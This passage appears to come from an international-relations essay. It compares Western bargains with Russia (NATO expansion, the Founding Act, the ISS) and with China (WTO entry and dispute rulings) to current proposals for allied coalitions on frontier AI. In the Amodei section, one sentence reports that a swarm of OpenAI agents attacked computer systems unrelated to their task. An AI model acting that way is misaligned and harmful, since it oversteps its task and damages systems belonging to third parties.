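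American officials used a version of this argument. According to a February 1990 record in the National Security Archive's *NATO Expansion* (2017), Secretary of State James Baker told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that a neutral Germany would undoubtedly acquire nuclear weapons, but that a Germany anchored in a changed NATO would not need them. Gorbachev seems to have accepted part of this, since he told Baker in May that there had to be an American presence in all European processes. In the treaty of September 1990, Germany accepted limits that recalled its promises of 1954. It capped its armed forces at 370,000, again renounced nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and agreed to keep foreign troops and nuclear weapons out of the former East Germany.

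Deudney and Ikenberry (2009), in *The Unravelling of the Cold War Settlement*, argued that the Cold War ended in a negotiated settlement based on mutual restraint, and that many Americans wrongly remember it as a victory won by President Ronald Reagan's military build-up. Earlier victors had usually disarmed the loser, but the nuclear treaties of this period put equal limits on both sides because both were equally vulnerable. After repeated invasions by Western armies, Russia's leaders now faced a group of democracies that seemed content to leave their country alone and perhaps to let it join them.

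According to records of the May talks, Gorbachev told Baker that Germany's membership in NATO would shift the balance of forces and end perestroika, his reform program. He suggested that Germany belong to both alliances or to neither, and said that if the Americans ignored Soviet concerns, he would ask for the Soviet Union to join NATO. He wanted the two alliances to give way gradually to a body based on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), a forum that included both superpowers and nearly all European states. Baker replied that this was only a dream, whereas NATO existed. A few days after Bush and Gorbachev met in June, the CIA concluded that Moscow had no concrete plan for such a body.

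Gorbachev also needed money. "We are not asking for a gift. We are asking for a loan," he told Baker. Bush could offer little beyond a trade agreement, but Kohl's government guaranteed a loan of 5 billion marks that summer. In September it promised another 12 billion, plus an interest-free loan of 3 billion, mainly to help move Soviet troops home. Meanwhile, East German voters had chosen parties that wanted quick unification, and East Germany adopted the West German mark in July. To stop unification, Gorbachev would have had to use his troops and give up the loans.

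Soviet weakness is enough to explain why Gorbachev gave way. Reassurance may help explain why he did so within months and without a crisis, which is all that Ikenberry claims. Deudney and Ikenberry (2011) acknowledged that scholars strongly disagree over whether the treaties were a true settlement or merely ratified a shift in power. But if Western institutions did reassure Moscow, Soviet leaders had good reason to care how those institutions would develop.

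### What Western leaders said about expansion

On January 31, 1990, the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, said in a speech that NATO should rule out expanding toward the Soviet border. A week later he told his British counterpart that this applied to other countries, such as Poland, as well as East Germany. On February 9 Baker told Gorbachev that if American forces stayed in a Germany within NATO, the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch to the east". Kohl gave a similar assurance the next day, and Gorbachev agreed in principle that the Germans could unite.

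Bush thought the Soviets should have less say. At Camp David later that month he told Kohl, "To hell with that. We prevailed and they didn't." American negotiators dropped Baker's wording, and the September treaty restricted NATO forces only in the former East Germany.

NATO (2014) denies that its leaders promised not to expand. It argues that the alliance makes formal decisions by consensus and in writing, and that no record of such a decision exists. It also quotes Gorbachev, who said in October 2014 that nobody had discussed expansion at all. A month later the Gorbachev Foundation (2014) published remarks in which he said that admitting new members had nevertheless violated the spirit of the 1990 agreements.

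*Deal or No Deal* (Shifrinson 2016) found that American officials repeatedly gave the Soviets informal assurances against NATO expansion from the spring to the fall of 1990, while taking positions that left the United States free to expand its role in Europe later. Similar assurances continued into 1991. In March, when the Soviet defense minister asked about Eastern European interest in joining NATO, the British prime minister, John Major, told him that "nothing of the sort will happen." In July, NATO's secretary-general, Manfred Wörner, told Russian legislators that 13 of the 16 members opposed expansion.

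Some of these leaders probably meant what they said. But their assurances did not bind later governments, and Moscow did not obtain a written commitment about Eastern Europe while it still had troops there to bargain with. Ikenberry's theory starts from the premise that such assurances are weak. Western institutions gave Moscow firm guarantees about what Germany could do, but no guarantee about how far NATO would expand.

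### Partnership for Peace

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic wanted to join NATO in case Russia recovered and threatened them again. President Bill Clinton's first response was the Partnership for Peace of January 1994, which was open to them and also to Russia and Ukraine. Each partner agreed on its own program of exercises and peacekeeping training with NATO. It could consult the alliance if it felt threatened, but it received no promise of defense. The Pentagon preferred the partnership to admitting new members because it did not divide Europe again.

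In September 1994 Clinton assured Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, that NATO would not surprise him and had no imminent timetable for expansion. Other officials in Washington were already pushing for faster expansion. On December 1, NATO announced a study of the requirements for new members. The Russian foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, was in Brussels to sign Russia's program under the Partnership for Peace, but he refused to sign after reading NATO's announcement. Four days later in Budapest, in front of Clinton and other heads of state, Yeltsin accused the United States of trying to split the continent again.

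The National Security Archive (2021) blames domestic politics in both countries, as well as Clinton's attempt to expand NATO while making Russia a partner. Republicans who favored expansion had just won control of Congress, while Russian politicians of every party opposed it. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore then promised that NATO would not act on new members before Russia's 1996 presidential election, but they would not put this in writing, though Kozyrev kept asking them to. Russia completed its entry into the Partnership in May 1995, and its troops later served alongside NATO's in Bosnia.

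### The Founding Act

In 1997 NATO prepared to invite Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, and offered Russia a separate agreement to make enlargement easier to accept. NATO's *Founding Act on Mutual Relations, Cooperation and Security* (1997) set up a Permanent Joint Council, where ambassadors would meet monthly and ministers twice a year. The two sides could decide and act together when everyone agreed, but neither could veto what the other did alone. Clinton (1997), in *Remarks on the NATO-Russia Founding Act and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that Russia would have "a voice in but not a veto over NATO's business".

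NATO also said that it had "no intention, no plan and no reason" to put nuclear weapons on its new members' territory, and that in the "current and foreseeable security environment" it would rely on its ability to send reinforcements rather than permanently station substantial combat forces there. Russia promised similar restraint. The wording left NATO to decide when the environment had changed and how many troops were substantial. NATO had refused to make the Act legally binding, according to British files described by Declassified UK, an investigative news outlet.

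In March 1997 Yeltsin told Clinton that the NATO-Russia Founding Act was "a forced step" and that he could not sign it unless NATO ruled out admitting the former Soviet republics, especially Ukraine, according to bne IntelliNews' *Clinton promised Yeltsin Nato expansion "no threat", newly declassified documents show*. He signed two months later without that condition. The Act instead affirmed every state's right to choose how to ensure its own security.

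The new Joint Council failed its first serious test in March 1999, when NATO began bombing Serbia to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The allies did not seek authorization from the UN Security Council because Russia and China would have vetoed it. Russia suspended its participation in the Joint Council, having learned that consultation could not stop a NATO decision on a matter it considered vital.

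Relations between NATO and Russia improved after the September 11 attacks in 2001. In May 2002 they replaced their existing council with the NATO–Russia Council, where Russia was one of twenty equal participants and no longer faced allies who had agreed on a common position beforehand. The participants practiced rescuing submarine crews and trained counter-narcotics officers for Afghanistan. The council made decisions by consensus, but NATO could still act without Russia.

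### The G8 and the Strasbourg court

Russia received more status in the Group of Seven (G7), the leaders' meeting of the large industrial democracies. Yeltsin joined its political sessions in 1994, which the National Security Archive describes as mainly a symbolic gesture to keep him engaged. Russia became a full member in 1998, making the group the G8, although its economy was smaller than that of several countries outside the group. The G8 had no charter, staff or formal votes, and the finance ministers of the original seven went on meeting without Russia. In March 2014 the other members suspended Russia by announcing that they would not attend the summit it was due to host.

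Russia accepted a far more demanding obligation in 1996, when it joined the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union. Its citizens could then sue their government before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. Russia usually paid the compensation the court ordered, but did much less to stop the abuses that led to repeated cases, particularly in Chechnya. From 2015 its own Constitutional Court could declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022. The United States is not a member, so these obligations bound Russia but not the leading state.

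### The International Space Station

In 1993 the Clinton administration invited Russia to join the space station that the United States was planning with Europe, Japan and Canada. The project was badly over budget and had survived a House vote that June by a margin of one. Russia had long experience with its own station, Mir, and underpaid rocket engineers whom other governments might hire to build missiles. The administration used the offer to press Russia to stop transferring rocket-engine technology to India, and NASA paid Russia $400 million for joint work that included flights to Mir.

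The partners designed the International Space Station so that each side needed the other. Russian engines raise its orbit, which slowly decays, while American solar panels supply most of its power and American gyroscopes normally hold it steady. This dependence also caused problems. Russia's government did not pay its contractors on time, and the module with the crew's living quarters reached orbit in July 2000, about two years late. After the United States retired the space shuttle in 2011, NASA had to buy seats on Russian capsules until 2020, eventually for more than $80 million each.

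The station kept working after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and after it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. In July 2022 NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to carry each other's crew members without payment, so that both would have someone aboard if one side's rockets could not fly. The head of the Russian agency said that same month that his country would leave after 2024, but Russia then agreed to stay until 2028 because it had no replacement ready.

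The International Space Station shows how the difficulty of leaving can keep two hostile governments working together, although the stakes were low. Each partner owns its modules and keeps legal control over them. The station gives no one a military advantage, and the agreement covers none of the subjects on which Russia and the West quarrel. The United States did not make a similar arrangement with China. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special approval, and China has built its own station.

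### The break of 2014 and 2022

NATO admitted seven more countries in 2004, including the three Baltic states that had been part of the Soviet Union. In April 2008 it declared that Ukraine and Georgia would one day become members but gave them neither a date nor a formal plan. Russia went to war with Georgia that August. Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, fled in February 2014 after mass protests. Russia then seized Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, and NATO suspended practical cooperation with Russia. In December 2021 Russia demanded that the alliance withdraw its forces to their positions of May 27, 1997, the day the Founding Act was signed. Two months later it invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale.

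Defense Priorities (2023), a Washington think tank that favors a restrained foreign policy, sets out the two main explanations for Russia's turn to violence. Realists tend to think NATO's expansion and American indifference to Russian concerns made a violent response more likely. Liberals attribute it to the nature of the Russian regime and to President Vladimir Putin himself.

Deudney and Ikenberry had combined parts of both explanations in 2009. They criticized NATO's expansion, the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and American support for oil pipelines that bypassed Russia. They argued that as Russia weakened during the 1990s, Washington came to believe it could ignore a settlement made between equals. But they also blamed the failure of Russian reform, which left a few people with most of the former state's wealth. Western advisers had urged rapid privatization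 with little concern for equality, whereas occupation officials in postwar Japan had strengthened unions and small farmers.

Yeltsin, who wanted Russia to join the West, objected to NATO expansion for years before Putin took office, which counts against the claim that Moscow invented the grievance later. But expansion explains Russia's loss of trust in the West better than it explains the invasions of Ukraine. Ukraine was non-aligned by law when Russia took Crimea, and the protests that preceded the seizure had started over a trade agreement with the European Union. In 2021 Putin published an essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. When Finland joined NATO in 2023 and more than doubled the length of the alliance's border with Russia, Moscow responded fairly mildly.

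Some formal ties remain. Russia still belongs to the United Nations, the IMF and the World Trade Organization (WTO), although Western governments withdrew its normal tariff treatment in 2022. The Founding Act might officially still be in effect, according to *Russia's history myths unmasked* (Lozo, 2026). From 2017 the allies rotated battalions through Poland and the Baltic states, partly so they could say they were complying with it. Germany has since begun stationing a brigade permanently in Lithuania.

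Western governments offered Russia consultation, status, money and a share in a space station, and never quite ruled out NATO membership. Only the space station made leaving expensive for both sides. NATO kept its promise on troops for about twenty years, but no council or treaty limited its decisions on the matters Russia cared about most. Russia had promised to respect its neighbors' borders, but other states could enforce that promise only through force or sanctions.

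### China's terms of entry to the WTO

Western governments dealt with China mainly through trade. It had regained its seats at the United Nations in 1971 and at the IMF and World Bank in 1980. In 1986 it applied to rejoin the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO. The negotiations lasted fifteen years, and China entered the WTO on December 11, 2001, on stricter terms than earlier members had accepted:

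- It cut its average tariff from about 15% to about 10% by 2005 and phased out most import quotas.
- It opened banking, insurance and other services to foreign companies in stages.
- It promised not to require foreign investors to hand over technology as a condition of approval.
- It agreed to let other members use special safeguards against surges of Chinese goods for twelve years, and to let them treat it as a non-market economy in anti-dumping cases, which made high duties easier to justify, for up to fifteen years.
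- It accepted a special review of its compliance each year for eight years, with a final review later.

The United States gave China permanent normal trade relations without having to lower its tariffs. Until then, it had decided each year whether to keep ordinary tariff rates for Chinese goods. It had always kept them, but the economists Justin Pierce and Peter Schott calculated that ending them would have raised the average rate from about 4% to about 37%. Once that threat was gone, companies could safely build factories in China to serve American customers.

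In March 2000, Clinton called the exchange the equivalent of a one-way street in America's favor, since China had to open its market while the United States only kept its own open. He also hoped that economic freedom and the internet would loosen the Communist Party's control. China and the United States accepted a common dispute system, in which panels of trade experts decide complaints and a standing Appellate Body hears appeals. If the losing government does not change its policy, the winner may get permission to impose retaliatory tariffs. Rulings cover future conduct and do not normally compensate companies for past losses.

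The WTO was a real joint institution that included a rising rival, although few Americans thought of China as a peer when it joined in 2001. China's economy was then about an eighth the size of the American one at market exchange rates, so Ikenberry's first condition, a wide gap in power, held. China was not a democracy, but it accepted detailed rules because it badly wanted secure access to foreign markets and its reformers wanted outside obligations to help them overcome resistance at home.

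### The responsible stakeholder

In September 2005 Robert Zoellick, the deputy secretary of state, said that China had joined the international system and should now act as a "responsible stakeholder" in it. He wanted it to protect foreign patents and copyrights, let its currency rise, press North Korea and Iran over their nuclear programs, and stop shielding governments such as Sudan's. In return he offered regular high-level talks and a larger role for China in shaping the system.

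The policy had no treaty and no agreed measure of success. China let its currency rise by about a fifth against the dollar over the next three years and voted for UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran. It moved the opposite way on other matters, notably in the South China Sea, where it built artificial islands after 2013 and put military equipment on them. Chinese officials objected that Washington alone was deciding what counted as responsible.

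IMF members agreed in 2010 to raise China's voting share to about 6%, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. By then China had founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Britain and Germany joined against American advice.

### Easy to join, hard to overturn

*The Rise of China and the Future of the West*, Ikenberry's 2008 article proposing to take in a more powerful China, described the Western order as "hard to overturn and easy to join". He argued that it was easy to join because its trade rules applied to all members alike, so a latecomer could grow rich by following them. Overturning it was hard because so many countries had a stake in it and nuclear weapons had ruled out the great wars through which rising powers used to replace old orders.

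In *Liberal Leviathan*, a talk on his book of the same name, Ikenberry (2011) added that China needed rules for its own protection. Countries losing to Chinese competition would want to discriminate against its goods, and the WTO protected China against this. He compared China with Japan, which had also risen within the system and gained a stake in it, though he expected China to be harder to integrate. Japan relied on the United States for its defense.

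Mearsheimer wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2021 that engagement with China may have been the worst strategic blunder any country had made in recent history. In his view, a state that grows rich will build military power and try to dominate its region, whatever institutions it has joined. He argued that the United States should have traded with China on terms that favored itself and withheld advanced technology. By 2021 China's economy was about three-quarters the size of the American one, and its navy was the world's largest by number of ships. The United States has since adopted part of his advice, including controls on exports of advanced chips.

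Mearsheimer (2018), in *The Rise & Fall of the Liberal International Order*, also argued that competition for security would come first in a world with more than one great power. He expected a thin global order to survive for managing trade, alongside separate American-led and Chinese-led blocs for security.

The United States probably could not have held China back in the way Mearsheimer wanted. China had grown at nearly 10% a year for two decades before it joined the WTO, and European and Japanese companies would have invested there anyway. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has argued that critics exaggerate what engagement promised, since most officials who supported it had not predicted that China would become democratic. But Mearsheimer was right that trade rules would do little to restrain China's armed forces, which the WTO was never meant to limit. Ikenberry was right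 that China would find it useful to work inside the system, at least in trade. The records of China's trade disputes provide a fairly direct test of this.

### Chinese compliance with rulings

China has usually changed its trade measures after losing WTO disputes over them. Trade specialists James Bacchus, Simon Lester and Huan Zhu reviewed the 22 completed cases brought against China up to 2018 and found that it took some step toward opening its market in all but one, which the complaining side had not pursued.

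China's steps to comply with trade rulings have varied in how much they achieved. China had limited exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, which made them cheaper for manufacturers inside the country than for those abroad. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained in 2012 and won in 2014, and China abolished the export quotas and duties the following year. The United States also won a ruling in 2012 against a Chinese company's monopoly on processing domestic card payments. China changed its rules but did not license a foreign firm to process payments in its currency until 2020, when it approved American Express. By then, local companies had taken over the market. The legal scholar Timothy Webster called this pattern "paper compliance".

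Many American complaints never reached a ruling because the practices were hard to prove or the rules did not clearly cover them. Officials could pressure a foreign company to share its technology without putting the demand in writing. State banks could favor an industry on the Party's instructions. China was also late in reporting provincial and city subsidies, which it first did in 2016. A government can also return to an old policy on a different legal basis. In April 2025 China again restricted exports of some rare earths, this time through a licensing system that it justified on national security grounds.

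China did obey rulings at some disadvantage to itself, though it was not a democracy. It also kept the parts of its economic system that mattered most to the Party. Agreements could bind it on tariffs and quotas that foreigners could see, much as satellites let the superpowers count missile silos, but they worked poorly on informal pressure and hidden subsidies.

### American conduct

The United States also complied at first with rulings it disliked. In 2002 President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The Appellate Body ruled against them in November 2003, the European Union threatened to retaliate against more than $2 billion of American exports, and Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. This is better evidence of restraint on the leading state than most examples from the 1940s and 1950s, although the United States ignored or delayed acting on some other rulings.

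American officials grew steadily more hostile to the Appellate Body. They complained that it missed its deadlines, created obligations that members had never accepted and treated its past decisions as binding. A 2011 ruling especially angered them. The judges held that majority ownership by the Chinese state did not by itself make a company a public body, which made it harder for the United States to put duties on goods that benefited from cheap state supplies.

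The WTO's Appellate Body had seven judges, needed three to hear a case, and could gain new ones only if no WTO member objected. This consensus rule let the United States, the most powerful member, disable the body. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the Trump administration blocked all appointments from 2017. In December 2019, too few judges were left to hear an appeal. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no judges, which keeps the ruling from taking legal effect.

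In July 2018 the United States put a 25% tariff on $34 billion of Chinese goods, citing forced technology transfer and theft of trade secrets. China retaliated, and both sides extended their tariffs to more goods. By early 2020 the average American tariff on Chinese goods had risen from about 3% to about 19%. The United States imposed the tariffs under Section 301 of a 1974 trade law. A WTO panel had accepted that law in 1999 after the United States promised not to find other members in breach of WTO rules before the WTO had done so. The Trump administration argued that much of what it objected to fell outside those rules. A panel ruled against the tariffs in September 2020, and the United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear cases.

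President Biden kept the tariffs and raised some of them. In April 2025 the two governments raised their tariffs on each other above 100% before agreeing to a truce. Their main written bargain, the "Phase One" deal of January 2020, was to be enforced through consultation and then through each side's own tariffs. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, but bought less than 60% of its total commitment, partly because of the pandemic.

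Domestic politics helps explain why the United States backed away from its trade arrangement with China. Ikenberry's theory predicts that an institution will create groups with an interest in keeping it, and American importers and exporters did lobby for trade with China. But competition from Chinese goods also cost jobs in American factory towns, perhaps two million by one widely cited estimate, and created a constituency against the arrangement. In January 2018 the United States trade representative told Congress that the United States had erred in supporting China's entry into the World Trade Organization on the terms it did.

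Ikenberry (2018), in *The end of liberal international order?*, argued that the Western order had developed in one half of a divided world, among countries with similar governments and a common enemy. After 1991 it spread to states with very different aims, which the old bargains could not accommodate. He saw a choice between a small order with deep commitments among democracies and a large one with thin commitments for everybody. He had been more confident about the order ten years earlier.

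Membership in the World Trade Organization offered China permanent access to the American market, an equal say in decisions made by consensus, and a court in which it could sue the United States. In return, China accepted enforceable limits on its trade policy but none on its military or political conduct. The United States accepted the same court and obeyed it often enough to show that it could restrain a leading state, but abandoned it when China had grown and the rulings were unwelcome. In 2020, China, the European Union and other members set up a substitute appeals process among themselves, which the United States has not joined. As a result, China and much of Europe still trade under enforceable rules that no longer operate between China and the United States.

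## A coalition of allies in frontier AI

The best-known Western proposals for frontier AI follow the smaller arrangement of the late 1940s, in which the United States tied itself to friendly states and left its rival outside. They do not try to build an institution with rules that the United States and China could enforce against each other, and none exists now. The supply of advanced AI chips makes a coalition of allies look practical. American firms such as Nvidia design the chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the machines that print their finest features. China depends on all of these companies for the best hardware.

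### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, proposed an "entente" of democracies in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Analysts at RAND, a research organization with close ties to the US military, were also using the term. The members would try to gain a clear lead in AI, even a temporary one, by securing the chip supply chain, building quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries. This lead would give them military superiority, which Amodei called the "stick". The "carrot" was a share in AI's benefits for a growing circle of countries that backed the coalition. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Eventually, the remaining adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same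 bargain.

*Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary on the essay, identified the offer of AI's benefits as the new element, since Washington was already restricting chip exports. The plan would use those benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and then use the same technology to defeat their censorship. The second step makes the offer very hard for Beijing to accept. West Germany and Japan joined the postwar order after losing both the war and the governments that had fought it, whereas China's government would have to concede while still in power, in return for technology meant to weaken its control at home.

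Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, described the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety standards, share intelligence and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. They might also approve AI-developed medicines under common rules, so that patients got them sooner. Democracies would found the coalition, and other countries could join once they met its standards. Amodei hoped the whole world would eventually join. If it did not, he expected the members to be in the strongest position to contain and outcompete the rest.

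Amodei proposed no council, votes or court, because each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. Two of his conditions would still constrain the United States. Sharing chips freely would end its power to ration them among its allies. Members would also have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression like those Amodei wants at home, which include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to bulk surveillance using data that agencies buy from private companies. The United States would therefore have to change its own laws to qualify for a coalition it was leading. Amodei does not specify who would tell the United States if it failed to do so.

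By September Amodei was more worried about speed. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of improvement. Their governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

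China limits how far this plan can go. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei feared that Chinese developers would run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and that even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate the democracies militarily. American companies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. To protect that lead, he asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China and to crack down on smuggling. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) again called for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and rejected a pause in development as neither feasible nor desirable.

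In 2024 he had imagined offering China terms once it could no longer compete. By 2026 he wanted some agreement while the two countries were still competing, but with the United States ahead. The room for such an agreement depends on the size of the American lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and argues that this matters more than a few months' lead in research. If so, the United States could slow its research and keep most of its advantage.

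### Coalition defense

A second proposal, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), starts from what hostile governments and terrorists might do with advanced AI. Philip Zelikow, who worked on German unification in George H. W. Bush's White House, wrote it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Jason Matheny, who was running RAND at the time. The paper argues that testing companies' products for safety is not enough, because an enemy might train a model for purposes that no company would attempt. It concludes that governments have to investigate such threats themselves and develop countermeasures, and compares this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle dangerous germs in secure laboratories. Governments would also study the danger that people might lose control of a highly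 capable model.

They proposed three circles of cooperation. The smallest would handle defense. A larger one would bring in the countries that produce AI and its components, and would include a suppliers' group. The largest would serve the rest of the world. They did not fix the inner circle's membership but wanted a "coalition of the ready, willing, and able". They started from the agreement under which the American and British AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, had begun to examine new models together before release.

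The partners would share threat assessments, countermeasures and some of the secret information needed to produce them. The US government would remain formally responsible for its own authoritative assessments. It would give up mostly secrecy and the habit of treating the subject as a purely American security problem. The arrangement recalls the 1958 nuclear agreement with Britain, which also rewarded an ally for progress it had made alone. Zelikow and his colleagues thought Britain might be ahead of the United States in sensitive evaluations of AI. An ally with little to contribute would probably get less in return.

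### A shared project under American leadership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, went much further toward pooled assets in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which he wrote in September 2024 and posted online in July 2025. He proposed that the United States and its allies build and run frontier AI together, in partnership with the leading companies. The members would be liberal democracies such as Britain, France, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The companies might include Nvidia, ASML, TSMC, Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic.

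Cost was one reason for sharing. Belfield expected a single frontier training run to cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade, and the data center for it to cost roughly ten times as much. Several governments could split the debt needed to pay for this, and private investors could carry part of it.

The members would start by jointly buying one cluster of chips and using it for one training run. If they were satisfied, they would buy the next generation of chips and build a larger cluster, probably every year or two. Chipmakers would eventually sell their newest products first to the partnership, and perhaps only to it for a time. Companies could still build smaller models on their own, but the largest training runs would move into the common project. Older chips would pass to licensed users in member countries.

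Members could use the finished model over the internet. Alternatively, the project could send the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to licensed organizations in each country. Belfield likened this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships fuel to inspected power stations. The main cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it.

Belfield considered three ways of making decisions: consensus, one vote per country, and votes partly weighted by money, as in the IMF. He judged that each risked deadlock or the United States being outvoted in its own project. He therefore expected the US government to decide, after notifying or consulting the others. Allies could negotiate terms before joining, and could later object or leave. They would have limited access to the results, while the United States would have the most.

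Belfield's model was the F-35 fighter program, in which allied governments helped pay for an American-led project and received contracts and places in the delivery queue according to their contributions. The program also shows the risk to allies. Turkey had invested in the aircraft and made hundreds of its parts, but the United States expelled it in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defense system. Turkey lost its contracts and the planes it had ordered. Similarly, an ally that left Belfield's partnership would leave behind its share of the cluster on American soil.

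The United States would still give up more under this plan than under the others. It would have to share access to its best models, and a secret training run would be much harder to arrange. It would also need to keep most participants broadly content, since they could withdraw their support. Belfield ranked the partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities. The partnership came first on five, including legitimacy and peacefulness, second on security, and last on feasibility.

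### What the allies could withhold

Belfield argues that allies have bargaining power because the United States needs ASML's machines, TSMC's factories, and materials and components from Japan and South Korea. Britain and Canada also have skilled researchers, and France, Canada and Scandinavia could supply cheap electricity. If the United States insisted on going alone, its allies could withhold these resources or put them into a project of their own. In his view, that would slow an American project relative to China's, which gives the United States a reason to include them.

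The threat to build a rival project is less convincing. When Belfield wrote, the European Commission was reportedly considering €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. Amazon alone planned to spend about twice that in 2026, mostly on infrastructure for AI. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also rely on American forces to defend them against China. Belfield doubted that these countries could replace those forces, or that Britain and France would extend their nuclear protection to Asia. He called the project without the United States "very much a second-best alternative".

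Withholding supplies is a stronger threat, but the allies also depend on the United States. ASML gets the light source for its most advanced machines from a subsidiary in San Diego. The United States also claims the right to control exports of some foreign-made chipmaking equipment because it contains American technology. When Washington tightened those rules in December 2024, it exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which had already imposed controls of their own. The two governments kept formal authority over their companies by adopting many of the restrictions Washington wanted.

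The allies' power is therefore greatest before a project begins, when the United States still needs their money and machines. France used this kind of leverage in the early 1950s, when Washington wanted German soldiers in Western defense and could not easily get them without French consent. The allies would gain little now by trading similar leverage for Washington's promise to consult them, unless they also kept control of something the project continued to need.

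The companies also have something close to a veto over the partnership. Buying out the leading AI firms would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke long lawsuits. The main law Belfield thought the government might use, the Defense Production Act, lets it put its orders ahead of other customers' but is less suited to running a company. Executives and staff hold much of their wealth in shares, and technology firms make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500. Belfield concluded that the companies would have to profit from the partnership and join willingly. Allied governments would then bargain with both American firms and the American government.

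### Pax Silica

The largest existing arrangement, Pax Silica, is narrower than any of these plans. It is a State Department initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals, energy and other things AI requires. Representatives of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and Britain joined the United States in launching it on December 12, 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). India signed in February 2026, during an international AI summit in New Delhi.

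Membership in Pax Silica grew at a summit in Washington on June 25, 2026. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported that nine new parties had signed, and The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported a total of 24 countries. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced that the Commission had signed for the European Union as a whole. Taiwan has endorsed the principles through a separate arrangement.

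The declaration commits its signatories to little. They recognize that reliable supply chains are indispensable to their economic security and agree to cooperate on them, as Lokmat Times (2026) reported when India joined. The declaration contains no promise of mutual defense and no procedure for outvoting or punishing a member. The practical work consists of separate projects, including a planned semiconductor plant in Israel and Pax Pass, a scheme for members that ship AI goods through Panama.

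Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026. Its emir appoints the government and political parties are illegal, so Pax Silica is not a club of democracies. It selects members for what they can supply, and Qatar has capital and energy. This approach departs from Amodei's plan to begin with democracies and from Ikenberry's condition that partners have open political systems. It fits better with Ikenberry's later article *Three Worlds* (2024), which described a loose American-led West competing with China and Russia for the support of the Global South. He thought the West had the advantage but would have to accommodate countries with different priorities.

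Observers disagree about what the group is for. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it as a coalition meant to compete with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), discussing India's membership, noted that some people saw it as a club whose members could exploit chokepoints in the chip industry, while the State Department had consistently presented it as an effort centered on AI.

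Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, makes the strongest case that Pax Silica will bind its members. In the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), he argues that a country that builds its digital systems on American chips, cloud services and models will face the cost of switching for decades. This resembles Ikenberry's argument that institutions become harder to leave as economies grow around them, but here the cost falls mainly on the customer. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on American models gives Washington leverage over it, while the United States can find other buyers. Fedasiuk himself warns of a backlash if the United States treats its partners "as vassals rather than stakeholders".

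The United States has also used the initiative to shape other countries' laws. At the June summit, nearly three dozen countries signed a second declaration favoring pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The Trump administration already held this position, so the declaration required no change in US policy.

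### The Paris Call

France has tried to gather a different group. On November 9, 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing of AI "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

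The governments of the United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. So American companies can make promises to French and Canadian officials that their own government has declined to make. These promises might give those officials information they would otherwise lack, but cannot limit what the US government does with AI or what it requires American companies to do.

### Do the allies get a say?

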